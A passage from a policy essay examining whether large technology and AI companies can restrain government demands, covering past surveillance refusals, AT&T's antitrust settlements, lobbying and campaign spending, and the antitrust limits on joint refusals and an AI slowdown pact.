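Market concentration explains less about these cases than it might seem to. Apple's leverage in 2016 came from its exclusive control over iPhone software, not from its share of the smartphone market, which was under half in the United States. A much smaller manufacturer would have had the same control over its own phones. In the Google and facial recognition cases, other companies could supply what the government wanted, so one large company's refusal had less effect.

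The Harvard chapter argues that large companies are better placed to fight government demands because they have money, legal standing and knowledge that individuals lack. Microsoft, for example, noticed that US prosecutors routinely attached secrecy orders to data requests, often with no end date, and sued in 2016. The Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017, and Microsoft dropped the case. A company that received only one such order would probably not have seen the pattern. But Yahoo lost despite its size, and Facebook lost a 2017 challenge to search warrants in a New York fraud investigation.

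With encryption, a company gives up its ability to comply before anyone asks, so its executives don't need the courage to refuse each new demand. Samuel (2018), in *The New Writs of Assistance*, doubts that companies can reliably resist once they have collected the data, because Congress and the courts have given the government broad powers to demand help. He would rather limit what companies learn about people and how long they keep it. But a government can require a company to keep the ability it was trying to give up, as the UK case shows, or may be able to break the protection itself, as the FBI did in 2016.

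Publicity helped companies gain allies. According to Rozenshtein, Apple's open letter helped it win the support of almost half of Americans in 2016. Reports of the UK order led the US government to get involved. It is less clear whether publicity decided any case, because Yahoo, which had to argue in secret, may have lost on the legal merits rather than because of the secrecy. Google in 2006 and Microsoft in 2016 won the clearest victories, both in court, though Congress could reverse Microsoft's. Overall, companies did best when they had a good legal argument and exclusive control over what the government wanted; they did not need to dominate a market, and dominance alone was not enough.

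### When the company supplies AI

If a company holds the only copy of someone's emails, the government cannot get them from a rival. An AI supplier usually provides a capability that the government applies to data it already has, so if the supplier refuses, the government keeps the data and may be able to use another model. Government agencies also buy personal data commercially. Chin (2023) describes an official report's finding that even the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not know the full extent of such contracts across its 18 units. The Contrarian warns that AI models can read and connect location records, faces and government files that agencies acquire from different sources. Limits on this analysis may therefore become more important than limits on the original disclosure of the data, but one AI company controls only its own part in the analysis.

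A warrant or subpoena can force an email provider to disclose records, while a government normally needs a contract to obtain an AI service. An AI company's refusal is therefore easier to defend legally than an email provider's, even though it is easier to get around. The closest precedent for forcing an AI company to comply is the 2016 San Bernardino case, in which the FBI wanted Apple to create new software. The case left open whether the government could compel that work, and an order to retrain a model so that it stopped declining military requests would raise a similar question.

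AI suppliers also have weaker commercial reasons to resist. When the government is the customer, the people it watches may have no business with the supplier to take elsewhere. Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 suggests that employees and public criticism can partly replace this customer pressure, but only if someone learns how the government is using the technology.

AI companies can still be surveillance intermediaries in Rozenshtein's sense when they store private customers' conversations, and they could protect those customers by keeping fewer records. But when the government is the customer, keeping fewer records weakens the company's check on it, because the company can't see whether the government has broken the terms of use.

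## Whether firms use their leverage to win favours from government

A company with leverage over a government can use it to win regulatory favours, such as a lenient outcome in an antitrust case. People who want AI companies to restrain the state have to hope that the companies will rarely do this. The AI Now Institute thinks they already do, and accuses large technology firms of bending the law in their favour and tying their futures to a government strategy of national dominance.

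### Lobbying, strategic importance and threats

Only some regulatory favours depend on leverage. Any company or trade group with money and contacts can lobby, even if no army or hospital needs its products. A company benefits from leverage when officials treat it gently because they fear losing or weakening something the state needs, which can happen without a threat. Less often, a company explicitly threatens to stop supplying the government unless officials do what it wants.

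| Route to the favour | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary lobbying | Records of meetings, spending or donations, followed by a result the company wanted |
| Strategic importance | Officials who cite their dependence on the company as a reason for the favour, and signs that a less important company would have fared worse |
| Threat to withhold supply | A statement linking continued supply to a demand, and a change in the government's conduct because of it |

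Strategic importance is the hardest of these to prove as a cause of favours, because an important company is usually also rich and lobbies the government. Companies can also make threats in private, so a lack of public threats is only weak evidence that they make none.

### How AT&T kept Western Electric in 1956

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System ran most of America's telephones and bought nearly all its equipment from an AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. Regulators based telephone charges on the Bell companies' costs, so customers paid for any overcharging by Western Electric.

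The antitrust case against AT&T ended in January 1956 with the company still in control of Western Electric. The House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) explains how, drawing on an investigation the committee published in 1959. In 1952 AT&T asked to delay the case until after the Korean War, saying that a trial would take Bell Laboratories staff away from defence work. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett supported the request in a letter based on a memo from AT&T's counsel, without checking whether the trial would need those staff. The attorney general refused the delay.

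The Eisenhower administration was more receptive. In June 1953 its attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel at a resort hotel in West Virginia and told him "that a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". He suggested that AT&T look for practices it could give up without real injury to its business. Soon afterwards Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a letter urging him to settle without separating Western Electric from AT&T, "in the interests of national defense". Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Laboratories, had written the letter for Wilson. Earlier that year Kelly had spent five months as an unpaid Defense Department consultant while Bell kept paying his salary.

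The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated AT&T, supplied another justification. In a 1955 letter, it told the Justice Department that its existing powers could provide substantial safeguards against excessive equipment prices. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, the commissioners had cut two caveats from the draft: that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, and that the FCC's powers depended on its resources. After receiving the letter, Brownell ordered a settlement that left Western Electric alone, which the two lawyers directing the case refused to sign.

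AT&T did make some concessions. It had to license its existing patents free of charge and its future ones at a reasonable royalty. It also had to limit itself to regulated communications, which meant abandoning some small operations in railway signalling, sound recording and typesetting. The restriction also kept AT&T out of computers, though its managers did not think this very significant at the time, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

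The patent licences were valuable to other companies. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. They found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Their 2017 working paper of the same title put the increase in follow-on innovation at 17%, mainly from young and small companies. One likely reason telecommunications did not benefit is that new equipment makers still had few customers, because the Bell companies kept buying from Western Electric. The public therefore gained from the settlement mostly in markets that AT&T had to stay out of.

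This is good evidence that a firm's strategic importance can win it a favour. Bell was building missiles, managing the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory and about to receive a major contract for SAGE, an air defence system. Defence officials gave this kind of work as their reason for intervening. The committee's account does not suggest that AT&T threatened to stop any of it. But AT&T's own people had prepared Lovett's memo and Wilson's letter, so these documents may be better evidence of how readily officials adopted what their supplier wrote than of how much they feared a break-up.

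The committee was not neutral either. Its Democratic majority had investigated a Republican administration, and in 1992 the committee retold the story to support a bill restricting AT&T's former local companies. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Antitrust Division, also wanted to resolve as many as possible of the 144 cases he had inherited, which could innocently explain a mild settlement. But the House Judiciary Committee reports that Barnes was still pressing for the separation of Western Electric in late 1954, so his wish to clear old cases does not explain why Brownell overruled him.

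### The same argument in 1981

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, this time to separate the local telephone companies as well as Western Electric. The trial began in January 1981, just before Ronald Reagan became president, and the Defense Department again opposed a break-up. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), written by an army colonel who worked in military communications, gives the fullest account of the Defense Department's efforts.

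On 21 February, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the attorney general that command and control of strategic weapons depended heavily on AT&T's network. In April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked for the antitrust case against AT&T to be dismissed. William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, told reporters that he did not "intend to fold up my tent and go away". Defense staff then wrote a longer paper, with help from AT&T and other companies, predicting "a lethal long-term effect" if the network broke up. AT&T offered the paper as evidence, which angered Judge Harold Greene because he thought the executive branch was meddling in the case.

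A task force from several cabinet departments formally recommended that Reagan order the case dropped. Baxter, who made the final decision, believed that AT&T could use steady profits from regulated local service to subsidise its other businesses and undercut their rivals. In September Greene ruled that the government's evidence showed repeated antitrust violations and that AT&T now had to refute it. The company settled in January 1982. It gave up its 22 local telephone companies but kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and it gained permission to enter the computer business.

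The Defense Department still depended on AT&T in 1981, so dependence alone cannot explain why the company avoided a breakup in 1956. The main difference was in the Justice Department, where Brownell had wanted to get rid of his case and Baxter wanted to win his. Baxter also had a trial already under way, before a judge whom AT&T's lawyers thought unfavourable to them. Strategic importance seems to have helped AT&T most when the officials deciding its case already wanted to be rid of it.

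Congress had also made a private arrangement more difficult. The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a court to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest, and requires the defendant to disclose its contacts with federal officials, apart from talks between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. This rule would probably have exposed Kelly's work on Wilson's letter. The 1956 settlement was one reason for the Act. Another was a 1971 settlement with the conglomerate ITT, which officials had reportedly softened in return for $400,000 towards a Republican convention. If that report was right, ITT bought the favour and did not need the government to depend on it.

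The Defense Department's warning also looks exaggerated in retrospect. By the end of 1983 the foreword to Bolling's book, which the National Defense University published, accepted that the break-up had weakened the network but said competition might make strategic communications better than ever. Officials who rely on one supplier know a lot about what they could lose, but they alone bear the trouble of changing suppliers, while they share the benefits of competition with everyone else. Someone who does not depend on the company therefore needs to check their warnings.

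### Musk's threat to withdraw the Dragon spacecraft

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX carries astronauts for NASA, made the clearest recent threat to withhold an essential service. In June 2025, SpaceX's Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had returned from its first crewed flight without its crew, and the only other option was Russia's Soyuz.

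On 5 June, during a quarrel over a tax and spending bill, President Trump suggested that the government could save billions by ending its contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied on his social network, X, that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. Hours later, a user with a small following told both men to cool off, and Musk answered, "Good advice. Ok, we won't decommission Dragon."

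Musk openly threatened an essential public service to defend his own contracts. But he withdrew the threat before the government had conceded anything, so the episode does not show that threats work. He may never have meant it, since SpaceX would also have lost a large business. The episode still shows that a quarrel between two people can put a service at risk when one of them controls its only provider.

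Later events are better evidence of strategic importance. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. Dependence on SpaceX may therefore have protected the contracts without any need for a threat. The Washington Post had reported that officials were urging SpaceX's competitors to speed up their own rockets and spacecraft. An explicit threat gives a government a strong reason to find other suppliers, so a company that wants to keep its leverage has a reason to avoid making one.

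### What AI companies have asked for

No frontier AI firm is publicly known to have threatened to cut off a government to win a favour. Anthropic's refusal was only about how the Pentagon used Claude. But the companies have asked for a lot in other ways.

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures and asked for relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government. It also wanted to keep the right to train models on copyrighted material, warning that without it "the race for AI is effectively over" and China would win.

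OpenAI's argument rested on the strategic importance of the whole American industry, rather than on the government's dependence on OpenAI. The request had mixed results. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry some of what it wanted without a vote in Congress. According to Sylvain, the administration seemed to be wavering on the issue by May 2026 because of a public outcry.

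OpenAI's influence on any of this is hard to judge, because Trump's advisers already favoured light regulation, and investors and other technology companies wanted it too. A favourable order that follows a company's request is at most evidence of successful lobbying.

It is even harder to say whether the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a favour. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. The Associated Press (2026) headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord would be a favour if it replaced a binding law that Congress or the administration would otherwise have adopted. Trump had rejected such guardrails only two weeks earlier, so the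 companies may have made small concessions for no new benefit. The accord will be much more valuable to them if officials later cite it as a reason to block state laws.

### Money on both sides of the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also put large sums into the 2026 elections through political committees, which can raise unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with founding backers that included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races through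 its own committees.

Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future and Meta together had $190 million, over nine times Anthropic's contribution. These figures are what donors had given or promised early in the campaign rather than final spending.

None of this spending is evidence that the firms have leverage. In 2024 Fairshake, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent more than $130 million on congressional elections, though no military depended on cryptocurrency. Lobbying budgets also follow wealth more closely than strategic importance. According to disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying, while Meta spent more than $26 million. Yet the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's Claude for classified work that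 year and used Meta's models much less.

The spending still matters to the argument for relying on powerful firms to check government. A donor can help remove a legislator who wants to regulate AI, or frighten others who want to do the same. If Congress is to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, its members must be able to act without fearing that the industry will spend against them. Divisions within the industry help, because a candidate attacked by one committee may get support from another, though whoever wins then owes the seat partly to AI companies.

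### Research on market power and political influence

Economists have tested the anti-monopolists' claim that economic power leads to political power. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti linked records of US mergers from 1999 to 2017 with data on lobbying and campaign contributions. They compared companies' political activity before and after mergers, and also compared companies that were more and less exposed to mergers. With both methods, they found that mergers led to large and lasting increases in lobbying by the companies and their trade associations. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

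Bigger companies have a stronger incentive to lobby because they keep more of the benefit of a favourable rule. Suppose a rule is worth $50 million to an industry and a lobbying campaign for it costs $10 million. In an industry of ten equal firms, each would gain $5 million, so no firm would pay for the campaign alone. In an industry of four equal firms, each would gain $12.5 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit.

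The study measures how much companies lobby, not how often they succeed. Some of the extra lobbying could be about getting the merger approved, though this would not explain why it persists for years. And a merger between two supermarket chains is weak evidence of what happens when a government depends on the merged company for national security.

*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the feedback between markets and politics. In the model, a policymaker can protect a leading company from competition, and the company can reward the policymaker for doing so. Protection increases the company's market power, which in turn increases its political power. Once the company is dominant enough, however, its interests and the policymaker's begin to diverge, roughly because a company with no serious rivals has less reason to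 reward protection. This divergence does not necessarily help consumers, because the policymaker may prefer an inefficient market in which the company still values protection enough to reward it.

That limit might be weaker for an AI company that the government itself depends on, since the company could offer officials something besides political support. The model does not cover this situation, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) comes closer. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI. He lists company influence as one cause, which he judges reversible, and society's dependence on AI as another, which he thinks would be difficult to reverse. He expects each to make the other worse. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they are plausible. A new government can stop listening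 to a company's lobbyists much faster than it can replace the company's software in every hospital and tax office.

### When the government punishes its suppliers

The Pentagon tried to drive Anthropic out of defence work while still using Claude, which is strong evidence that strategic importance does not reliably win a firm favours from government. However, officials became friendlier once Anthropic had Mythos to offer.

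Other powerful companies have also had trouble with the government. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegal monopolies in internet search and search advertising, in a case that had continued under presidents of both parties. In April 2025 Trump called Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, after a report that the company might show shoppers how much tariffs added to prices, and Amazon said it would not do so. The AI Now Institute cites this as an example of technology companies giving in to the administration's political demands. In September 2026 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026).

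Yet Sylvain describes the White House as the technology industry's "most powerful friend and lobbyist", partly because it has pressed the European Union to weaken its rules on competition and data collection. The same essay condemns the punishment of Anthropic. Both descriptions can be right if the administration rewards politically friendly companies and punishes those that oppose it. A company that wants favours from such a government has a reason to give up its red lines, since by refusing it could lose more than the contract. This is a more immediate worry for AI than a company threatening to switch off its models, because it can happen even when the company has little leverage, as long as the government has favours to give.

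### Asking for stricter rules

Some AI companies have asked for regulation of themselves, which seems to contradict the idea that they use their influence for private ends. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when it became law that December, while asking for a national standard.

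OpenAI's position has changed more. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 the company called for mandatory national rules, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026). A national law could be stricter than today's state laws, or it could mainly serve to override them, so the request shows little until the details are known.

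A company can sincerely ask for regulation and still benefit from it. Many compliance costs are about the same for large and small companies. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for a company with $100 million. Executives who support the rule because they fear a catastrophe will also face fewer competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between moral and commercial supporters of a rule "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked having the Sunday market to themselves. A single AI company can have both kinds of motive for supporting a rule.

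The Bell System benefited in this way for decades. AT&T persuaded Congress and the states that telephone service was a natural monopoly, and state regulators then generally refused to license a second company where one already operated. A 1921 law exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. By 1934 the commission had approved 272 of 275 acquisitions, according to the House Judiciary Committee. AT&T's managers may well have believed that a single network served the public best, but regulation still protected them from competition.

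The design of a rule is therefore better evidence than the motives of its supporters. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep small companies out. It could still give Anthropic some advantage over large rivals, because Anthropic already published much of what the law requires and those rivals might have to change more. A licensing system that covered every new developer would be more suspect, especially if existing companies helped write the licensing test.

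## Whether refusals can hold in a less concentrated industry

A company with few rivals has more to gain from lobbying and more to offer officials, which is a reason to want more rivals. But each extra rival gives a government another place to buy when one company refuses. People who distrust both the state and the companies would like a less concentrated industry whose refusals still hold. Whether that is possible depends on what makes a refusal hold when the government can buy from another company.

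### Four ways to reduce dependence

The strength of a company's refusal is roughly the delay it causes the government. That delay is the total time the government needs to obtain a substitute, clear it for use and move its work across, using whichever available substitute is fastest overall. Any measure that makes a government less dependent on one company shortens at least one of these steps.

Suppose an intelligence agency does its analysis with one company's model. Approving a rival's model takes 18 months, as Pentagon suppliers said it once did, and moving the agency's software to that model takes another six.

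| Situation | Obtain and clear (months) | Move the work (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cleared supplier, slow clearance | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| New entrants get clearance in three months | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Models also share a common interface | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The agency has already cleared a second supplier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The second model already runs alongside the first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

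New entrants make it more likely that a government can replace a firm that refuses, and they may be more willing to sell than established firms. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract because its private customers paid it far more. A young company may need the money and prestige of a defence contract, as Reflection presumably did when it signed with the Pentagon before releasing a model. An entrant could instead advertise stricter limits than its rivals, but a government trying to get around a refusal would not buy from it.

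Open-weight models most directly weaken a developer's leverage over government, because the developer can then withhold only what open models cannot yet do. The government may not need a frontier model to sort phone records or read messages. But open weights also let auditors, courts and journalists run the models, though they would still lack the government's data and budget.

Portability between suppliers is the measure American judges currently seem most willing to order. In September 2026 a federal judge declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange. She instead ordered changes that included letting publishers export their data so they could switch more easily, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Similar rules for AI would make it easier for hospitals and schools, as well as the Pentagon, to leave a supplier. Switching would still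 take time, because two models can respond differently to the same instruction and an agency has to test the new one before relying on it.

**Buying from several developers** requires no change in the industry. Military buyers have done this for decades and call it "second sourcing". In 1984 the US Air Force, unhappy with Pratt & Whitney's fighter engine, gave General Electric three-quarters of the next year's orders. But a second source costs money. The Pentagon spent about $3 billion on an alternative engine for the F-35 before cancelling it in 2011.

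This last measure weakens the case that concentration will preserve a check on the state. A rich buyer can diversify its suppliers even when only three or four companies sell what it wants, and a refusal gives it a reason to start, as Anthropic's gave the Pentagon. A supplier's leverage over such a customer may therefore last for only one serious dispute. A city police force or a small country is less able to pay for a backup supplier, so refusals will tend to restrain weak governments more than powerful ones.

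All four measures weaken a single company's veto, so the conflict is real in that case. A dispersed industry could still restrain a government if every adequate supplier refused the same thing.

### Refusing separately

Refusals are harder to sustain with more suppliers because a government needs only one of them to agree. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of abandoning a red line in any year, independently of the others. With n suppliers, the chance that all of them keep it for five years is 0.95⁵ⁿ, which is 77% for one supplier, 28% for five and 8% for ten. Real companies watch each other, so they might keep to the red line more reliably than this, or all abandon it soon after the first one does.

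Money makes a joint refusal harder to sustain. If five companies would otherwise share a $200 million contract equally, each gives up $40 million by refusing, but a company that accepts while the others refuse gets the whole $200 million.

In at least one industry, companies acting separately have nevertheless kept up their refusals for years. Hospira, the only American maker of an anaesthetic that most US states used in executions, stopped producing it in January 2011. Lundbeck, a Danish company, then restricted sales of another drug to keep it from being used in executions. By the time Pfizer announced similar controls in 2016, more than 20 drug companies had them. These refusals delayed many executions, although no single company dominated the supply of all the drugs a state might use.

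The drug companies gave up little by refusing to supply executions, which brought in almost no revenue and were bad for business to be associated with. Surveillance and military contracts are much more lucrative. European export controls also helped restrict the supply of execution drugs, but the states eventually found substitutes. Some bought from pharmacies that mix drugs to order and passed laws to hide the sellers' names, while Alabama began using nitrogen in 2024. In 2025 the United States carried out more executions than in any year for over a decade.

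### What antitrust law says about refusing together

A signed pact would make each company less tempted to stop refusing, since it would know that its rivals had promised to refuse too. But the pact would also be an agreement among competitors, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, courts treat some of these, including price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

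Two Supreme Court decisions address when a boycott with a political aim is legal. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the boycotters were private lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to defend people too poor to hire their own. The city paid $30 an hour for court time and $20 for other work. In September 1983, about 90 of the roughly 100 lawyers who did most of this work stopped taking new cases. Within ten days officials feared the criminal courts would collapse, and the city soon raised both rates to $35.

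The lawyers argued that they were petitioning their government and that better pay meant better defence for poor people. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low, but held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. It found that the First Amendment did not protect the boycott because the lawyers had sought an economic advantage for themselves. Competitors may jointly lobby for a law that restrains trade, the Court explained, but these lawyers had used the boycott itself to get the law they wanted.

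In 1966, black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to press for desegregated schools, black police officers and equal treatment in shops. The merchants sued, and a state court awarded them about $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that the First Amendment protects a peaceful boycott meant to bring about political and social change. The boycotters could be liable only for losses caused by violence.

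Now suppose that five AI companies sign a pact not to supply any government agency with AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

| | Trial Lawyers | Claiborne Hardware | The AI pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refuses | Competing sellers | Customers | Competing sellers |
| Who bears the pressure | A city government | Merchants and local officials | Federal agencies |
| Aim | Higher fees | Equal rights | No mass surveillance with their models |
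| Gain for participants | Direct and financial | Rights owed to everyone | Perhaps indirect |
| Result | Illegal | Protected | Undecided |

The companies would argue that their aim is like that of the residents of Claiborne County, because they are giving up revenue and not seeking a higher price. This argument is respectable, and it would be stronger if the pact covered one narrowly defined use and left each company free to set its other terms.

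The government would answer that the firms are sellers who have agreed not to compete for a customer. It could add that they do gain from the pact, which protects each of them from losing the work to a less scrupulous rival. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, claiming that insurers might use them to deny patients proper care. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful even under the rule of reason. It reasoned that customers were entitled to decide what information to buy. The Pentagon similarly says it is entitled to decide how to use a model.

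The companies would be legally safest if they agreed to refuse only surveillance that is already illegal, since an agency could hardly claim damages for being denied help breaking the law. Such an agreement would also achieve the least, because the government usually maintains that everything it does is lawful.

No court has decided such a case. The companies might well win with a First Amendment defence on these precedents, but they would have a fair chance of losing. Losing could be expensive, because the United States can sue for three times its losses when an antitrust violation injures it as a customer. The administration that wanted the surveillance would also control the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring the case.

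### The 2026 fight over slowing AI development

In September 2026, AI companies began testing cooperation on slowing AI development. This did not involve refusing to serve governments, but it started a public argument about when rival AI companies may agree to hold back.

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, then for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually for coordination worldwide. The second step raised the antitrust problem. According to Holland & Knight, it could include shared checkpoints, where a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass agreed tests before its developer went further, as well as limits on computing power or on using AI to improve AI.

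Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly backed him the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for an exemption before starting. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

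Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want to represent other subscribers nationwide, and they claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the subscribers accept each company's right to slow down alone and object only to "collective restraint". The complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories, who described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

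The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. Their suit includes both Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). An essay and some approving replies may show a shared opinion rather than a commitment, and companies trying to hide a cartel seldom announce it. But Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he knew some of the proposed coordination might be illegal without one.

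### The case against an exemption

Competition officials from both parties were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use safety rules to keep competitors out. His predecessor Lina Khan said existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not forbid genuine cooperation on safety.

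The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the 2014 model covers technical matters such as vulnerabilities and defences. Agreements about release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation are closer to the decisions competitors are supposed to make alone.

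By early October the companies seemed to want more than Amodei's narrow waiver. They had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The same day, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, called the request a "ruse". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), they do not reject safety talks among the companies, but propose structuring them without an exemption until Washington has what they call real leadership.

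Their suspicion is reasonable, since a few companies that agree on how fast to improve their products have also agreed on how hard to compete. But refusing any exemption is also risky if the danger is real. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, which was the complaint in the July statement.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred a middle course. There was little support among them for a statutory exemption but considerable interest in guidance, such as "business review letters", in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). In that case, engineers banned competitive bidding on the ground that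 cheap work would be dangerous, and the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

The lawsuit is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November the judge refused to separate the company's part of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

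Nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The companies also face a separate lawsuit for planning to slow down.

### What carries over to refusing a government

If the *Buist* plaintiffs succeed in treating public statements as an agreement, executives will also have to be careful about what they say publicly about red lines. In February 2026 Altman said he had obtained guarantees against the same two uses that Anthropic had ruled out. Companies that reach the same position separately have not made an agreement. But if one chief executive had published a call for all rivals to refuse the Pentagon and the others had replied "agreed", the government could have quoted those statements as evidence of an agreement, as the plaintiffs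 do now.

The objection that coordination is moat-digging, a way for leading companies to keep out competitors, applies less well to a pact to refuse surveillance work. A coordinated slowdown could protect the leaders from being overtaken, especially if it came with rules that small companies could not afford to follow. A refusal pact helps competitors instead, because it leaves lucrative contracts for companies that have not signed. It would start to look like moat-digging only if the signatories also pressed cloud companies to cut off developers that took the work.

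The largest difference is government permission. A president who fears losing control of AI might approve a joint slowdown, and several officials have invited companies to talk about safety. But no administration has an obvious reason to grant a waiver for a boycott of itself. Even a friendly administration could not fully protect the companies, since its guidance would bind only federal agencies and a later administration could withdraw it. As the Mondaq analysis notes, private plaintiffs could still sue, and courts would treat the guidance as persuasive at most.

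Companies can still cooperate without making a pact. They can lobby together for a ban on a particular kind of surveillance, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint petitions for legislation. They could probably also share research on how to detect misuse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about waivers suggests. But these kinds of cooperation would not stop another company from selling the government what the others refuse to sell.

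### Common licence terms and professional codes

Companies could use the same restrictions without agreeing with each other to keep them. A standards body or a university might publish template clauses, and each developer could decide alone whether to adopt them. The developers of BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, used a "responsible AI licence" that prohibits a list of harmful uses. Shared wording would make red lines easier for commanders to plan around and reduce the patchwork of rules that worries Palmer Luckey.

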